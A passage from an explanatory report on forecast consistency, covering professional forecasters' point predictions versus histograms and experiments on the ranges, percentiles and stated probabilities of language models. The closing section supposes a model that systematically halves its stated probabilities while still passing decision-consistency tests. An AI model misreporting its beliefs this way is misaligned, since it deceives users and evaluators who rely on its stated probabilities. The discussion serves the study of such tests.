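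Individual forecasters tended to repeat their mismatches. The table compares forecasters whose earlier mismatch was in the favourable direction with those whose earlier prediction fitted their mean.

| Later mismatch | Share after an earlier mismatch of the same kind | Share after an earlier fit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth too high, next quarter | 24.8% | 8.5% |
| Growth too high, three years later | 25.8% | 7.3% |
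| Inflation too low, next quarter | 32.7% | 9.6% |
| Inflation too low, three years later | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The three-year figures rest on only about 60 earlier mismatches for each variable. The persistence is also modest. The correlation between a forecaster's implied percentiles in consecutive quarters was 0.26 for growth and 0.22 for inflation, and at most 0.15 for surveys a year or more apart. If each forecaster always reported the same percentile, but different forecasters chose different ones, the correlation would have been close to 1.

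### Later surveys and the euro area

*Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) found the same pattern in a longer sample of 154 US surveys from 1981 to 2019, and included forecasts for the following year. Of the growth forecasts made almost two years ahead, 18% were above the bounds on the mean and 5% were below. For inflation, 16% were below and 5% were above. The mismatches were not confined to a few forecasters or a few surveys.

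European forecasters show a similar bias. Manzanares and García (2007), in *Reporting biases and survey results*, found that point predictions in the European Central Bank's survey were higher for growth and lower for inflation than the same forecasters' distributions suggested. The bias remained after averaging the predictions, which would have largely cancelled out errors that were as likely to be too high as too low. Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, cites similar findings from the Bank of England's survey, especially for growth.

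Forecasters did not always lean towards low inflation. Between 2014 and 2019, about 16% of the US inflation forecasts made in the first half of the year for the following year were above the bounds on the mean, and 13% were below. Inflation may already have been so low that forecasters no longer saw a further fall as good news.

### Testing the explanations

Each of the main explanations predicts something that economists can look for in the data.

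| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Forecasters report different targets | Predictions that don't fit the mean fit the median or the mode |
| One kind of error costs forecasters more | The gap between prediction and mean depends on uncertainty and nothing else the forecaster knows |
| Forecasters round their probabilities | Allowing for rounding removes most mismatches |
| Forecasters update histograms less often than points | Mismatches are most common when the histogram has barely changed |
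| Histograms are hard to fill in | Mismatches increase with the number of intervals used |
| Forecasters shade their predictions to impress others | The lean depends on who will see the prediction |

#### Different targets

Some of the mismatches arise because point predictions can target the mean, the median or the mode. Clements (2008), in *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts*, counted a prediction as consistent if it fell within the bounds on any of the three. Even so, about one growth prediction in ten and one inflation prediction in six fell outside all three sets of bounds in first-quarter surveys. These mismatches still leaned towards higher growth and lower inflation. For growth, 7.9% of predictions were above all three sets of bounds and 2.6% were below, while for inflation 4.6% were above and 11.3% were below.

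The survey also asks for the probability that output will decline. Forecasters don't have to choose between a mean and a median when they report this probability, so comparing it with their histograms avoids the question of targets. Clements's earlier paper, *Internal consistency of survey respondents' forecasts* (2006), made this comparison and found that the histograms tended to imply a higher chance of decline, so they were again more pessimistic than the direct answers.

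#### Unequal costs of error

A forecaster who loses more by predicting too little growth than too much should aim high. If the costs are in the ratio of 7 to 3, the best prediction is the 70th percentile, by the same reasoning as for pinball loss. In a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, that is 0.52 points above the mean. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the gap. More generally,

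best prediction = mean + φ × standard deviation

where φ depends on the costs and the shape of the distribution.

Some of the evidence fits this formula. Engelberg and colleagues found that point predictions tended to be further from the median when the fitted distribution was wider, with correlations of 0.25 for growth and 0.29 for inflation. But Clements (2008) found that in first-quarter surveys this gap also varied with the latest figure for growth or inflation. Under the formula, the latest figure shouldn't affect the gap once uncertainty is accounted for.

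The point predictions were also too accurate to fit this explanation. A forecaster who deliberately moves away from the mean should expect a larger squared error, yet the average squared error of the growth predictions was 53% of that of the histogram means in 1981–1991 and 72% in 1992–2006.

Clements then gave the histograms their best case by comparing each mismatched prediction with whichever mean within the histogram's bounds proved most accurate. Favourable growth predictions were still more accurate in 1981–1991 and about as accurate in 1992–2006. Favourable inflation predictions were more accurate from 1981 onwards, but not before. This is strong evidence that the histograms were poor forecasts, but weaker evidence against the idea that forecasters shaded their predictions because they minded errors in one direction more than the other. If a forecaster's beliefs are too pessimistic,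 a prediction shaded upwards for any reason can be more accurate than the mean of those beliefs.

#### Rounding

Rounding does little to explain the mismatches. Forecasters often give round probabilities, but Clements reports that Engelberg and colleagues got much the same results after allowing for this. In *Rounding of probability forecasts* (2008), Clements also examined how rounding affects the comparison between the stated chance of a decline in output and the histogram. In his 2025 paper, he lists rounding among the explanations that failed to account for the mismatches.

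#### Outdated histograms

Forecasters might update their histograms less often than their point predictions, because a histogram takes more work and attracts less attention. If economic news was mostly better than expected, this would make the point predictions more favourable than the histograms. Clements (2008) found limited support for this explanation. Between the first and second quarters, histogram means reflected the latest average forecast less than point predictions did, but the results for later quarters were mixed.

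The 2025 paper tested the idea more directly by measuring how much each histogram had changed since the previous survey. Forecasters had left between 6% and 18% of histograms unchanged, depending on the variable and how far ahead they were forecasting. For growth forecasts made in the last quarter of the year, predictions fitted 94% of the least revised histograms but only 82% of the most revised ones. If outdated histograms caused the mismatches, the least revised 25% should have had the most. Larger revisions were still associated with more mismatches when Clements compared forecasters within the same survey, which removes the effect of unusually uncertain times.

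Another result suggests that neither answer simply lags behind the other, because each seems to move partly on its own. When forecasters raised their growth prediction for the current year by one percentage point, it ended up about 0.25 points higher relative to the histogram mean. When they raised the histogram mean by a point, the prediction ended up 0.39 points lower relative to it.

#### Difficulty

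Forecasters who used more intervals had more mismatches. Between 1992 and 2006, 7% of growth predictions were above the bounds when forecasters used two intervals, and 57% were when they used all ten. But forecasters use more intervals when they are less certain, and Clements could not fully separate the difficulty of the task from the uncertainty. Difficulty also doesn't explain why the mismatches tend to be in a favourable direction.

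In 2014 the Philadelphia Fed halved the width of the inflation intervals in its survey to half a percentage point. The share of fourth-quarter point predictions that lay within the bounds on the forecaster's mean then fell from 89% to 79%. Clements suggests that the more detailed form may have been harder to complete. However, the bounds are as wide as the intervals, so their width halved too. The same gap between a prediction and the mean became more likely to count as a mismatch, even if forecasters were no less consistent.

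#### Deliberate shading

Forecasters may shade their predictions to win clients or attract publicity. The survey gives them little reason to do this, because they don't see one another's answers before responding and the Fed publishes individual forecasts without names. But Clements points out that they may submit the predictions they have already made public. A test for shading would have to compare anonymous forecasts with public ones, or find forecasters whose incentives changed. His 2008 paper does not investigate the question.

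### Whether to keep asking for a best guess

Engelberg and colleagues concluded that surveys should stop asking for point predictions. A single number does not show how uncertain the forecaster is, and forecasters with identical beliefs may summarize them differently. The published "consensus" forecast is the median of the point predictions, so it can change when new members who summarize their beliefs differently join the panel, even if nobody's view of the economy has changed. Surveys could instead collect distributions and calculate a mean or median from each.

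Clements argued that this would discard the better forecast. In the 2025 data, mismatched pairs had less accurate histograms than matched pairs, but their point predictions were not much worse. A mismatch was therefore mainly a sign of a poor histogram.

The advantage of point predictions over histogram means was greatest just before the year ended. For inflation, the median squared error was 0.004 for point predictions and 0.042 for histogram means. Much of this difference could come from the form's use of intervals, since even someone who knew the exact inflation rate could only put 100% on the interval containing it. If the interval is one percentage point wide and the rate is equally likely to be anywhere within it, using the midpoint as the mean gives a median squared error of about 0.06. This source of error matters much less for forecasts of the following year, and there the point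 predictions' error was usually only 5% to 15% smaller than that of the histogram means.

Clements's 2012 paper gives further reasons to distrust the histograms. Forecasters should give more weight to new data as the year goes on. Their point predictions followed this pattern, but their histogram means did not clearly do so. The histograms also put too much probability on high inflation and, early in the year, on low growth. In one example, which Clements did not present as typical, a forecaster's histogram mean for inflation in 2000 jumped from 1.7% to 4.0% between the first and second quarters.

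Many forecasters probably don't derive both answers from a single model. In a 1991 study that Clements cites, 51% of a panel of forecasters named judgment as their most important technique. A forecaster might refine the point forecast carefully and then fill in a histogram around it from memory. Clements (2014), the published version of *Probability distributions or point predictions?*, again concluded that surveys should keep asking for point forecasts.

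Both sides have a good case, because point predictions were often more accurate but nobody knows exactly what they represent. Surveys could keep asking for point predictions but specify the target, as Gneiting recommended. If the target were the mean, forecasters who gave one outside their own bounds would be contradicting themselves, however they weighed different errors.

### Percentiles from the public

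People without forecasting experience can make more basic errors. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble. In one format, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Some lists ran in the wrong order, from high to low, and others rose and then fell like a bell curve, which the researchers took as a sign of confusion.

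A reversed list can come from a coherent forecast. Someone who gives 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 roubles may have read "5%" as the chance that the rate will be above the stated value, instead of at or below it. If so, sorting the list would recover the intended forecast. Someone who writes 80, 90, 100, 90 and 80 may have tried to draw the distribution's shape, and sorting those numbers would produce a forecast the person didn't intend.

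Despite these errors, the percentile format was the better measure of forecasting skill. When participants repeated the same sets of questions in a later survey with the formats swapped, the correlation between their two accuracy scores was 0.58 for percentiles and 0.26 for probabilities of fixed intervals. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues didn't ask for a separate best guess, so their study shows that people can give crossed percentiles but not how often people's best guesses conflict with their percentiles.

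### Why direction matters

A single mismatch could come from a misread question or a careless histogram. Such slips should make the prediction too high about as often as too low, so ten independent slips would all fall on the same side only about once in 500 times. Engelberg and colleagues found 232 inflation predictions outside the bounds on the mean, and 217 of them were too low. These cases were not independent, because the same people answered repeatedly and everyone in a given quarter had seen the same economic news. Even so, random slips can't plausibly explain such a lopsided split, especially since European forecasters' mismatches tended to go in the same direction.

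Even if point predictions differ from histograms in a consistent direction, the direction doesn't identify the cause. The forecasters may have reported a favourable percentile because they thought some errors were worse than others, filled in histograms that were more pessimistic than their considered view, or adjusted their predictions to suit an audience. Only the last of these requires a dishonest answer. If a request for a prediction doesn't specify a percentile, a forecaster can honestly give the 70th, and one who fills in a histogram badly may believe every number in it.

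## Experiments on the ranges that language models state

Economists ask professional forecasters for a best guess and a distribution together, but most experiments on language models collect only a range. Researchers then calculate coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Coverage measures calibration, and it can also reveal contradictions, because some patterns of hits and misses can't occur if a model's ranges are consistent with one another.

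### Percentiles within one answer

In July 2026 an independent researcher asked six models how many species belong to various groups of birds. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 (2026). Each model gave 54 answers, each with a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. None of the 324 answers had the percentiles in reverse order. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of reversal would be about 1%.

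The weaker models did contradict themselves across questions, sometimes giving a genus more species than the family that contains it. Every species in a genus also belongs to its family, so no percentile for the genus can be higher than the same percentile for the family. If the family's 90th percentile is 60, for instance, the family has at least a 90% chance of having 60 species or fewer, and so does the genus. Each question had its own session, so the model couldn't compare its answers. The stock-market forecasts described earlier had a similar pattern, with far more incoherence across sessions than within one prompt.

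Larger benchmarks contain many more forecasts but provide little evidence about whether the quantiles within each forecast are in order. Merrill and colleagues collected five percentiles per forecast from 29 models and also tried three small open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Between 40% and 97% of the small models' answers were usable, depending on the model and the data. Most of the unusable answers contained no percentiles, only remarks on how to build a forecast. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, similarly discarded answers that lacked three valid numbers, and most of the discarded answers were requests for clarification. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, told models to keep the lower bound at or below the upper one, which made reversed bounds unlikely.

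The bird test therefore comes closest to counting reversals, but it is small. It also required all three percentiles together, which makes it easier to keep them consistent.

### Nested intervals and the requested confidence level

Coverage can show indirectly that intervals fail to nest. If a model's 95% intervals contain the true value less often than its 60% intervals for the same questions, at least one 95% interval doesn't contain the corresponding 60% interval, because otherwise the 95% intervals would contain the true value at least as often.

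In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024) for intervals at five confidence levels. The 6,926 questions all had numerical answers and came from company reports, medical exams and a test of general knowledge. The table shows coverage at three of the levels.

| Model | Questions | 60% intervals | 80% intervals | 95% intervals |
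|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Finance | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Medicine | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Finance | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

On the general questions, GPT-4o mini's coverage was 1.8 percentage points lower at the 95% level than at the 60% level. If the model answered the same questions at both levels, then in at least 1.8% of cases the 60% interval contained the true answer but the 95% interval missed it. The share of intervals that didn't nest could be much higher, because comparing coverage can't detect a failure when both intervals contain the answer or both miss it. Each interval came from a separate request, so random variation between answers may explain some of these failures.

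Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the requested level and the width of the interval. It was between −0.01 and 0.02 for both models on all three sets of questions. They suggest that the models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust it when instructed. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it pools raw widths from questions with very different scales. Answers to the general questions ran from −128 to almost 10 trillion. If one question in 1,000 had an answer in the trillions and the rest had small answers, the correlation would be only about 0.01 even if a model made every interval twice as wide at the 95% level as at the 60% level. The flat coverage is better evidence, since wider intervals should have contained more answers.

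The wording of the prompt may also have confused the models. For a 95% interval, the chance of an answer below the lower bound should be (100 − 95)/2, or 2.5%. The formula printed in the paper's appendix instead gives 100 − 95/2, or 52.5%. For a 60% interval, it gives a 70% chance of an answer below the lower bound and a 70% chance of one above the upper bound, which is impossible. The formula may be only a printing error, and the prompt also asked plainly for 60% or 95% certainty. But if the models received the formula as printed, their instructions were contradictory.

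Relative to the size of the numbers involved, the models' intervals were widest for finance, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest for general knowledge, where coverage was highest. The widths therefore partly reflected difficulty, even though they hardly changed with the requested confidence level.

### A theory of truncated beliefs

Epstein and colleagues found similarly flat coverage at higher confidence levels. Their benchmark, FermiEval, takes rough estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Models answered with a range between two whole powers of ten. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at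 the 99% level.

The fall from 63% to 59% means that on at least about 20 of the 500 test questions, the 90% interval contained the answer but the 95% interval missed it. Some of these pairs of intervals could still fit a single distribution, because the prompt didn't specify how to split the remaining probability between the two ends.

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model infers a full distribution but uses only a slice of it in each session, as if the slice were the whole. Suppose each slice holds 65% of the probability, and in one session it runs from the 10th to the 75th percentile of the full distribution. For a 90% interval, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end. The resulting bounds are roughly the 13th and 72nd percentiles of the full distribution, with only 58.5% of the probability between them. If the full distribution is well calibrated,

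coverage = share of probability in the slice × requested level

With a 65% slice, the predicted coverage is 58.5%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to what GPT-4o mini achieved.

The truncation theory does worse at lower confidence levels, which FermiEval didn't test. It predicts that coverage at the 60% level will be less than two-thirds of coverage at the 95% level. On Bahaj and colleagues' medical questions, GPT-4o mini's coverage was about 60% at both levels. The theory would predict 38% at the lower level. Truncation might explain why the model's high-confidence intervals were too narrow, but not why its 60% intervals were just as wide.

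If the theory is right, quantiles from separate sessions should sometimes cross. A session that uses the top 65% of the distribution gives the 67.5th percentile as the median. Another session that uses the bottom 65% gives the 58.5th percentile as the 90th, which is lower. If the position of each slice is random, as the theory assumes, a median from one session would exceed a 90th percentile from another about 3% of the time. Within a single session, both numbers would come from the same slice and stay in order. FermiEval collected only lower and upper bounds, so it doesn't test this prediction.

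Epstein and colleagues proved that if the theory holds, a researcher can recover the full distribution's 5th percentile by asking for many 90% intervals and taking the 5th percentile of their lower bounds, whatever the size of the slice. In the example, the lower bounds are spread evenly between roughly the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution, and the point 5% of the way along that range is the 5th percentile.

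Bahaj and colleagues' results offer some support for combining sessions. They merged three of GPT-4o mini's answers at the same confidence level by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, which raised average coverage from 18% to 34% in finance and from 68% to 76% in general knowledge. Merging intervals this way cannot lower coverage, but a gain this large shows that the answers differed substantially between sessions.

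### Written ranges and token probabilities

FermiEval also compared GPT-4o mini's written ranges with its token probabilities. The researchers asked the model for only the power of ten, as a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They added up these probabilities, starting with the most likely number, until the total passed the requested confidence level. For example, a model might put 40% on a million, 30% on ten million, 15% on 100,000 and 10% on 100 million. These add up to 95%, so the 90% range would run from 100,000 to 100 million.

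| Requested level | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model put a fair amount of probability on values that its written ranges excluded. The token probabilities came from a request for one number, so this is a disagreement between two measurements of the same model, not a contradiction within one set of answers. The ranges taken from those probabilities nest automatically, because a higher confidence level only adds numbers to the list.

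The wider ranges, which came from token probabilities, were better forecasts only at some confidence levels. Epstein and colleagues scored them and the written ranges with a proper scoring rule that penalizes both width and misses. At the 90% level, the written ranges scored better, 27.9 against 33.3, where lower is better. The token probabilities scored better at the 95% and 99% levels, where the rule penalizes misses more heavily. Tuning may explain part of this advantage. Epstein and colleagues describe adjusting the probabilities on 500 training questions, although they also write that the method needs no separate data for calibration.

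### Newer models and the wording of the request

More recent models do respond to the requested level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals around quantities in the news. All three models widened their intervals as the level rose, but too little, and the shortfall in coverage was largest at the highest level. Two other models had higher coverage when the prompt asked for 90% intervals than when it gave no level. Coverage rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.

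Newer models may have learned what a confidence level means, but these experiments don't establish this. They used different questions and prompts from Bahaj and colleagues' study, and neither study gave the same test to both generations of models. Rising coverage also shows only that intervals widened on average, so some of the 95% intervals could still have been narrower than the 80% intervals for the same question.

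The share of outcomes that a model's intervals cover depends heavily on the task. Hobor and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 9% to 44%. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage was 43%, whereas its 90% intervals had covered 65% to 73% of outcomes in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests.

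Part of that difference may come from the phrase "95% confidence interval", which Hobor and colleagues used in at least some of their prompts. In survey research, the phrase usually describes sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from questioning only some of the population, which is small when a survey includes thousands of people. A model that doesn't know the survey's result should give a much wider interval, but it could reasonably have read the prompt as asking for the survey's margin of error. No experiment has separated this explanation from ordinary overconfidence on these questions.

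In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high increased its coverage from 65% to 73%. Hobor and colleagues found that higher effort widened models' intervals relative to their estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage across the models.

### A rising upper tail

A distribution can be coherent and still lean too far in one direction. Merrill and colleagues examined how this lean changes with a model's general ability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026.

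In one experiment, researchers gave the models the first 60 days of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabeled numbers. Cases were growing exponentially, but a public-health measure would later bring them down. More capable models scored worse on forecasts 210 days ahead, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth that also ended in a sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone didn't cause the worse scores. More capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further.

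Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of a computer strategy game and of measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962. The table shows how the percentiles changed with capability.

| | Strategy game, longest forecasts | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the stated 90th percentile, average model | 61% | 21% |
| Correlation of capability with that share | 0.53 | 0.54 |
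| Correlation of capability with the share below the 10th percentile | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of capability with the distance from median to 90th percentile | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of capability with the distance from 10th percentile to median | 0.70 | 0.32 |

More capable models placed the 90th percentile higher, while the share of outcomes below the 10th percentile hardly changed. In the strategy game, the gap below the median also grew with capability, almost as consistently as the gap above it. The distributions didn't necessarily become more skewed, because skewness depends on the sizes of the gaps, and rank correlations measure only how consistently a gap grows.

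Raising the 90th percentile also made it better calibrated, because it was usually too low in both data sets. Among the measles forecasts, 79% of outcomes were at or above it. But a few forecasts that are far too high can outweigh many small improvements in pinball loss. If the outcome is 500 cases, a 90th percentile of 1,000 has a loss of 50, while one of 100,000 has a loss of 9,950.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to extend a series of Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of 1985–1989, and the prompt identified only the general type of data. In its written reasoning, the model noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices, which added "downside uncertainty". It then wrote "But following the trend" and gave medians about seven million times higher than the outcome.

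Mentioning a risk and giving a median that ignores it isn't necessarily contradictory. If the model gave reform a 20% chance, its median could still follow the trend, but its 10th percentile would have to reflect successful reform. A high 10th percentile would mean the model had mentioned the risk without giving it much weight. Merrill and colleagues report only the median for this example.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain such forecasts. Four models of varying ability correctly identified the economic crisis in 46 of 48 questions about episodes of hyperinflation. Telling the models what the data represented reversed the link between capability and accuracy for COVID-19 cases, but had no effect on it for hyperinflation.

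Training a model to follow instructions can also increase the error, even when the model isn't asked for percentiles. Merrill and colleagues had Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, continue the simulated epidemics as strings of numbers, and compared versions with and without this training. In the longest-range forecasts, the training made the error at least ten times larger for 41% of the epidemics in the 70-billion-parameter model and for 63% in the 405-billion-parameter one.

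### Asking for the same belief in different formats

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tested whether the format of the request affects a model's estimates. Their 178 questions concerned statistics such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a particular range of mercury in their blood. The researchers asked GPT-4o, from 2024, and o4-mini, from 2025, to express their uncertainty in three ways:

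- the parameters of a normal, lognormal or beta distribution, which are standard curves for symmetric quantities, skewed positive quantities and proportions
- five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, with a choice of the same three curves
- a mean and a standard deviation, again with a choice of curve

The format made no important difference to accuracy or calibration. But these measures are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether a model gave the same distribution in each format. If one format produced an estimate 10 too high and another produced one 10 too low, the errors would be equally large.

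The prompts also defined a best guess in different ways. The percentile format described the median as the best estimate. The format with a standard deviation asked for a "best guess (mean)" but defined it as the most likely value, which is the mode. One of the prompt's examples describes the revenue of small businesses, in thousands of dollars, with a lognormal distribution that has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150. The median of that distribution is 214 and its mode is 158. A model could therefore report 250, 214 or 158 for the same belief, depending on which part of the instructions it followed.

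Specifying a curve also makes new contradictions possible. A lognormal distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile must equal the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Another example in the prompt describes house prices as lognormal, with a 5th percentile of 280, a median of 420 and a 95th percentile of 680. Since 420 is 1.5 times 280, the 95th percentile should be 630. The percentiles are in the right order and fit many other distributions, but not a lognormal one. For answers like this, the curve has to be fitted to the percentiles approximately.

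Asking for parameters can produce much larger errors. The main parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a median of $30 requires a value of about 3.4. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 would imply a median of about $10 trillion. Comparing that answer with a sensible best guess would show a very large contradiction, but the cause would be a mistake about units.

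There is less evidence on weighted estimates, in which a model lists several possible values and gives each a weight. In Jhang's earlier example, the weighted estimates of GPT-6.1, a 2026 model, closely matched its single answer. But that is only one case, and it concerned a probability rather than a forecast of a quantity.

### Round numbers and coarse scales

Because FermiEval uses whole powers of ten, a model's intervals at different confidence levels can look identical even when the model has distinguished them correctly. Suppose a model's distribution is bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, centred on a million, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Its 90% interval runs from 10^4.4 to 10^7.6, and its 95% interval from 10^4.0 to 10^8.0. Rounded to whole powers, both run from 10^4 to 10^8, while the 99% interval runs from 10^3 to 10^9.

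Rounding could account for some of the flat coverage in FermiEval, but not for the fall in coverage between the 90% and 95% levels, because a 95% interval that contains the 90% interval before rounding still contains it after both are rounded to the same scale.

When models aren't told how precise to be, they may still favour round numbers, as they did in the investment portfolios mentioned earlier. In a list of percentiles, this tendency would create ties mainly between neighbouring levels, such as the 75th and 80th. The studies of ranges described above weren't designed to measure this.

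In the bird test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a wider variety of confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was less well calibrated, so a model that states finer-grained confidence values isn't necessarily better calibrated.

### Best guesses and ranges in the same answer

Some models add a range to a best guess without being asked. In an example from Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.1 forecast that greater Montreal would have 4.76 million people in 2027, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The best guess is slightly above the middle of the range, which would fit a distribution with a longer lower tail. But the model didn't attach a probability to the range or say whether 4.76 million was a mean, median or mode, so almost any best guess inside the range would have been consistent with it.

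Hobor and colleagues explicitly asked language models for a best guess and a 95% interval, and each answer contained both. Their data would therefore allow a comparison like the one Engelberg and colleagues made for professional forecasters. Hobor and colleagues instead used the pairs to measure accuracy, coverage and the width of each interval relative to its best guess.

Their method of correcting overconfidence would hide any conflict between the two. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on questions with known answers to work out how much to widen its intervals on other questions. In Hobor and colleagues' version, the corrected interval extends equally far on either side of the best guess:

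corrected interval = best guess ± multiplier × original width

Suppose a model gives a best guess of 35 and an interval from 40 to 60, which is impossible if the best guess is a median. With a multiplier of 1.5, the corrected interval extends 1.5 times the original width of 20 on each side of the best guess, so it runs from 5 to 65. Epstein and colleagues instead moved both ends of the original interval outward by the same amount. A shift of 10 would turn 40 to 60 into 30 to 70, which also contains 35.

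Qin and Andriushchenko could also have made a comparison, because they asked models with a search tool for a median along with the two bounds. But when they compared the width of the intervals with the size of the errors, they used the midpoint of each interval as the point estimate. The midpoint can differ considerably from the median. In the permit forecast used earlier, the 80% interval from 20 to 100 days has a midpoint of 60 days, while the median is 40.

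None of these studies reports how often a model's best guess conflicted with its own range, and they don't show a consistent bias in one direction like the one economists found in professional forecasts. Renda and colleagues found that models' distributions tended to be too high in all three of their subject areas, including a US health survey. On percentage questions from the same survey, Hobor and colleagues found a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%. The two studies used different models, questions and formats, so format alone may not explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

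Simulated surveys could also be used to compare a model's point predictions with its stated ranges. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, play chief financial officers who had answered a real survey. For each of 6,075 responses, the model rated its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers asked for only one number each time, so there was no range to compare it with.

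The researchers asked every question three times, which gives an idea of how much separate answers vary by chance. The standard deviation between repeated answers averaged 2.2 points. If a best guess from one session and a median from another both varied by that much around the same value, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A 5-point difference in a single pair of answers would therefore be weak evidence that the model had given two different forecasts.

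## Comparing stated beliefs with choices and internal signals

A contradiction shows that a model's answers can't all be right, but a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone else to accept the statement. If a model gives a best guess of 35 days and a median of 40, the numbers don't show which of them it believes, or whether it believes either. Researchers have looked for evidence of a model's beliefs in its decisions, in its answers when it has no reason to mislead, and in its computations before it writes.

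### Whether decisions match stated probabilities

Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions about patients in four tasks. Two tasks used real records, one for structural heart disease and the other for diabetes. The other two used simulated children with fever or crying, based on probability models that a pediatrician had built. For each of 200 patients per task, the model stated the probability of the condition in one session and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in another. In a single session, the model could pick the action that fits the probability it had just stated.

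The researchers tested two conditions that should hold if a model acts on the probability it states, however it weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has inferred about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis should add no further information. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in half of them. Both halves should then be equally likely to be ill. If 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill and only 15% of the others are, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

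As the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should also move steadily towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted patients into five groups by stated probability and calculated a monotonicity margin, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative margin means that no set of preferences would make the choices move steadily in that direction.

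| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the decision | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Decisions carried some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the amount varied widely. For diabetes, knowing Llama 4 Scout's decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 30%, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5's. The average reductions for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are uncertain enough that the true values could be zero. Correcting the stated probabilities for poor calibration didn't remove the extra information.

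The models did better on monotonicity. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and clearly negative in one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task. In the other six, it could have been zero.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If a further detail about a patient can take several values, the overall probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities given each value, weighted by how likely that value is. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and no model was consistently best. A model's decisions can therefore follow its stated probabilities fairly closely even when those probabilities are incoherent.

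### Why passing does not prove truthful reporting

A model can pass both tests while misreporting every probability. Suppose it halves each one, stating 30% when it believes 60%, and diagnoses the condition whenever its real belief is above 50%. Doubling the stated figure gives the real one, so the decision adds no information. Diagnoses also become more common as the stated figure rises. An observer who doesn't know the model's preferences would conclude that it is cautious and diagnoses whenever the probability is above 25%.

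Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes could show that patients given a 30% probability of illness are ill 60% of the time, but an honest model with poor judgment could make the same error. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Passing the tests means only that some near-rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs could have made the same choices.

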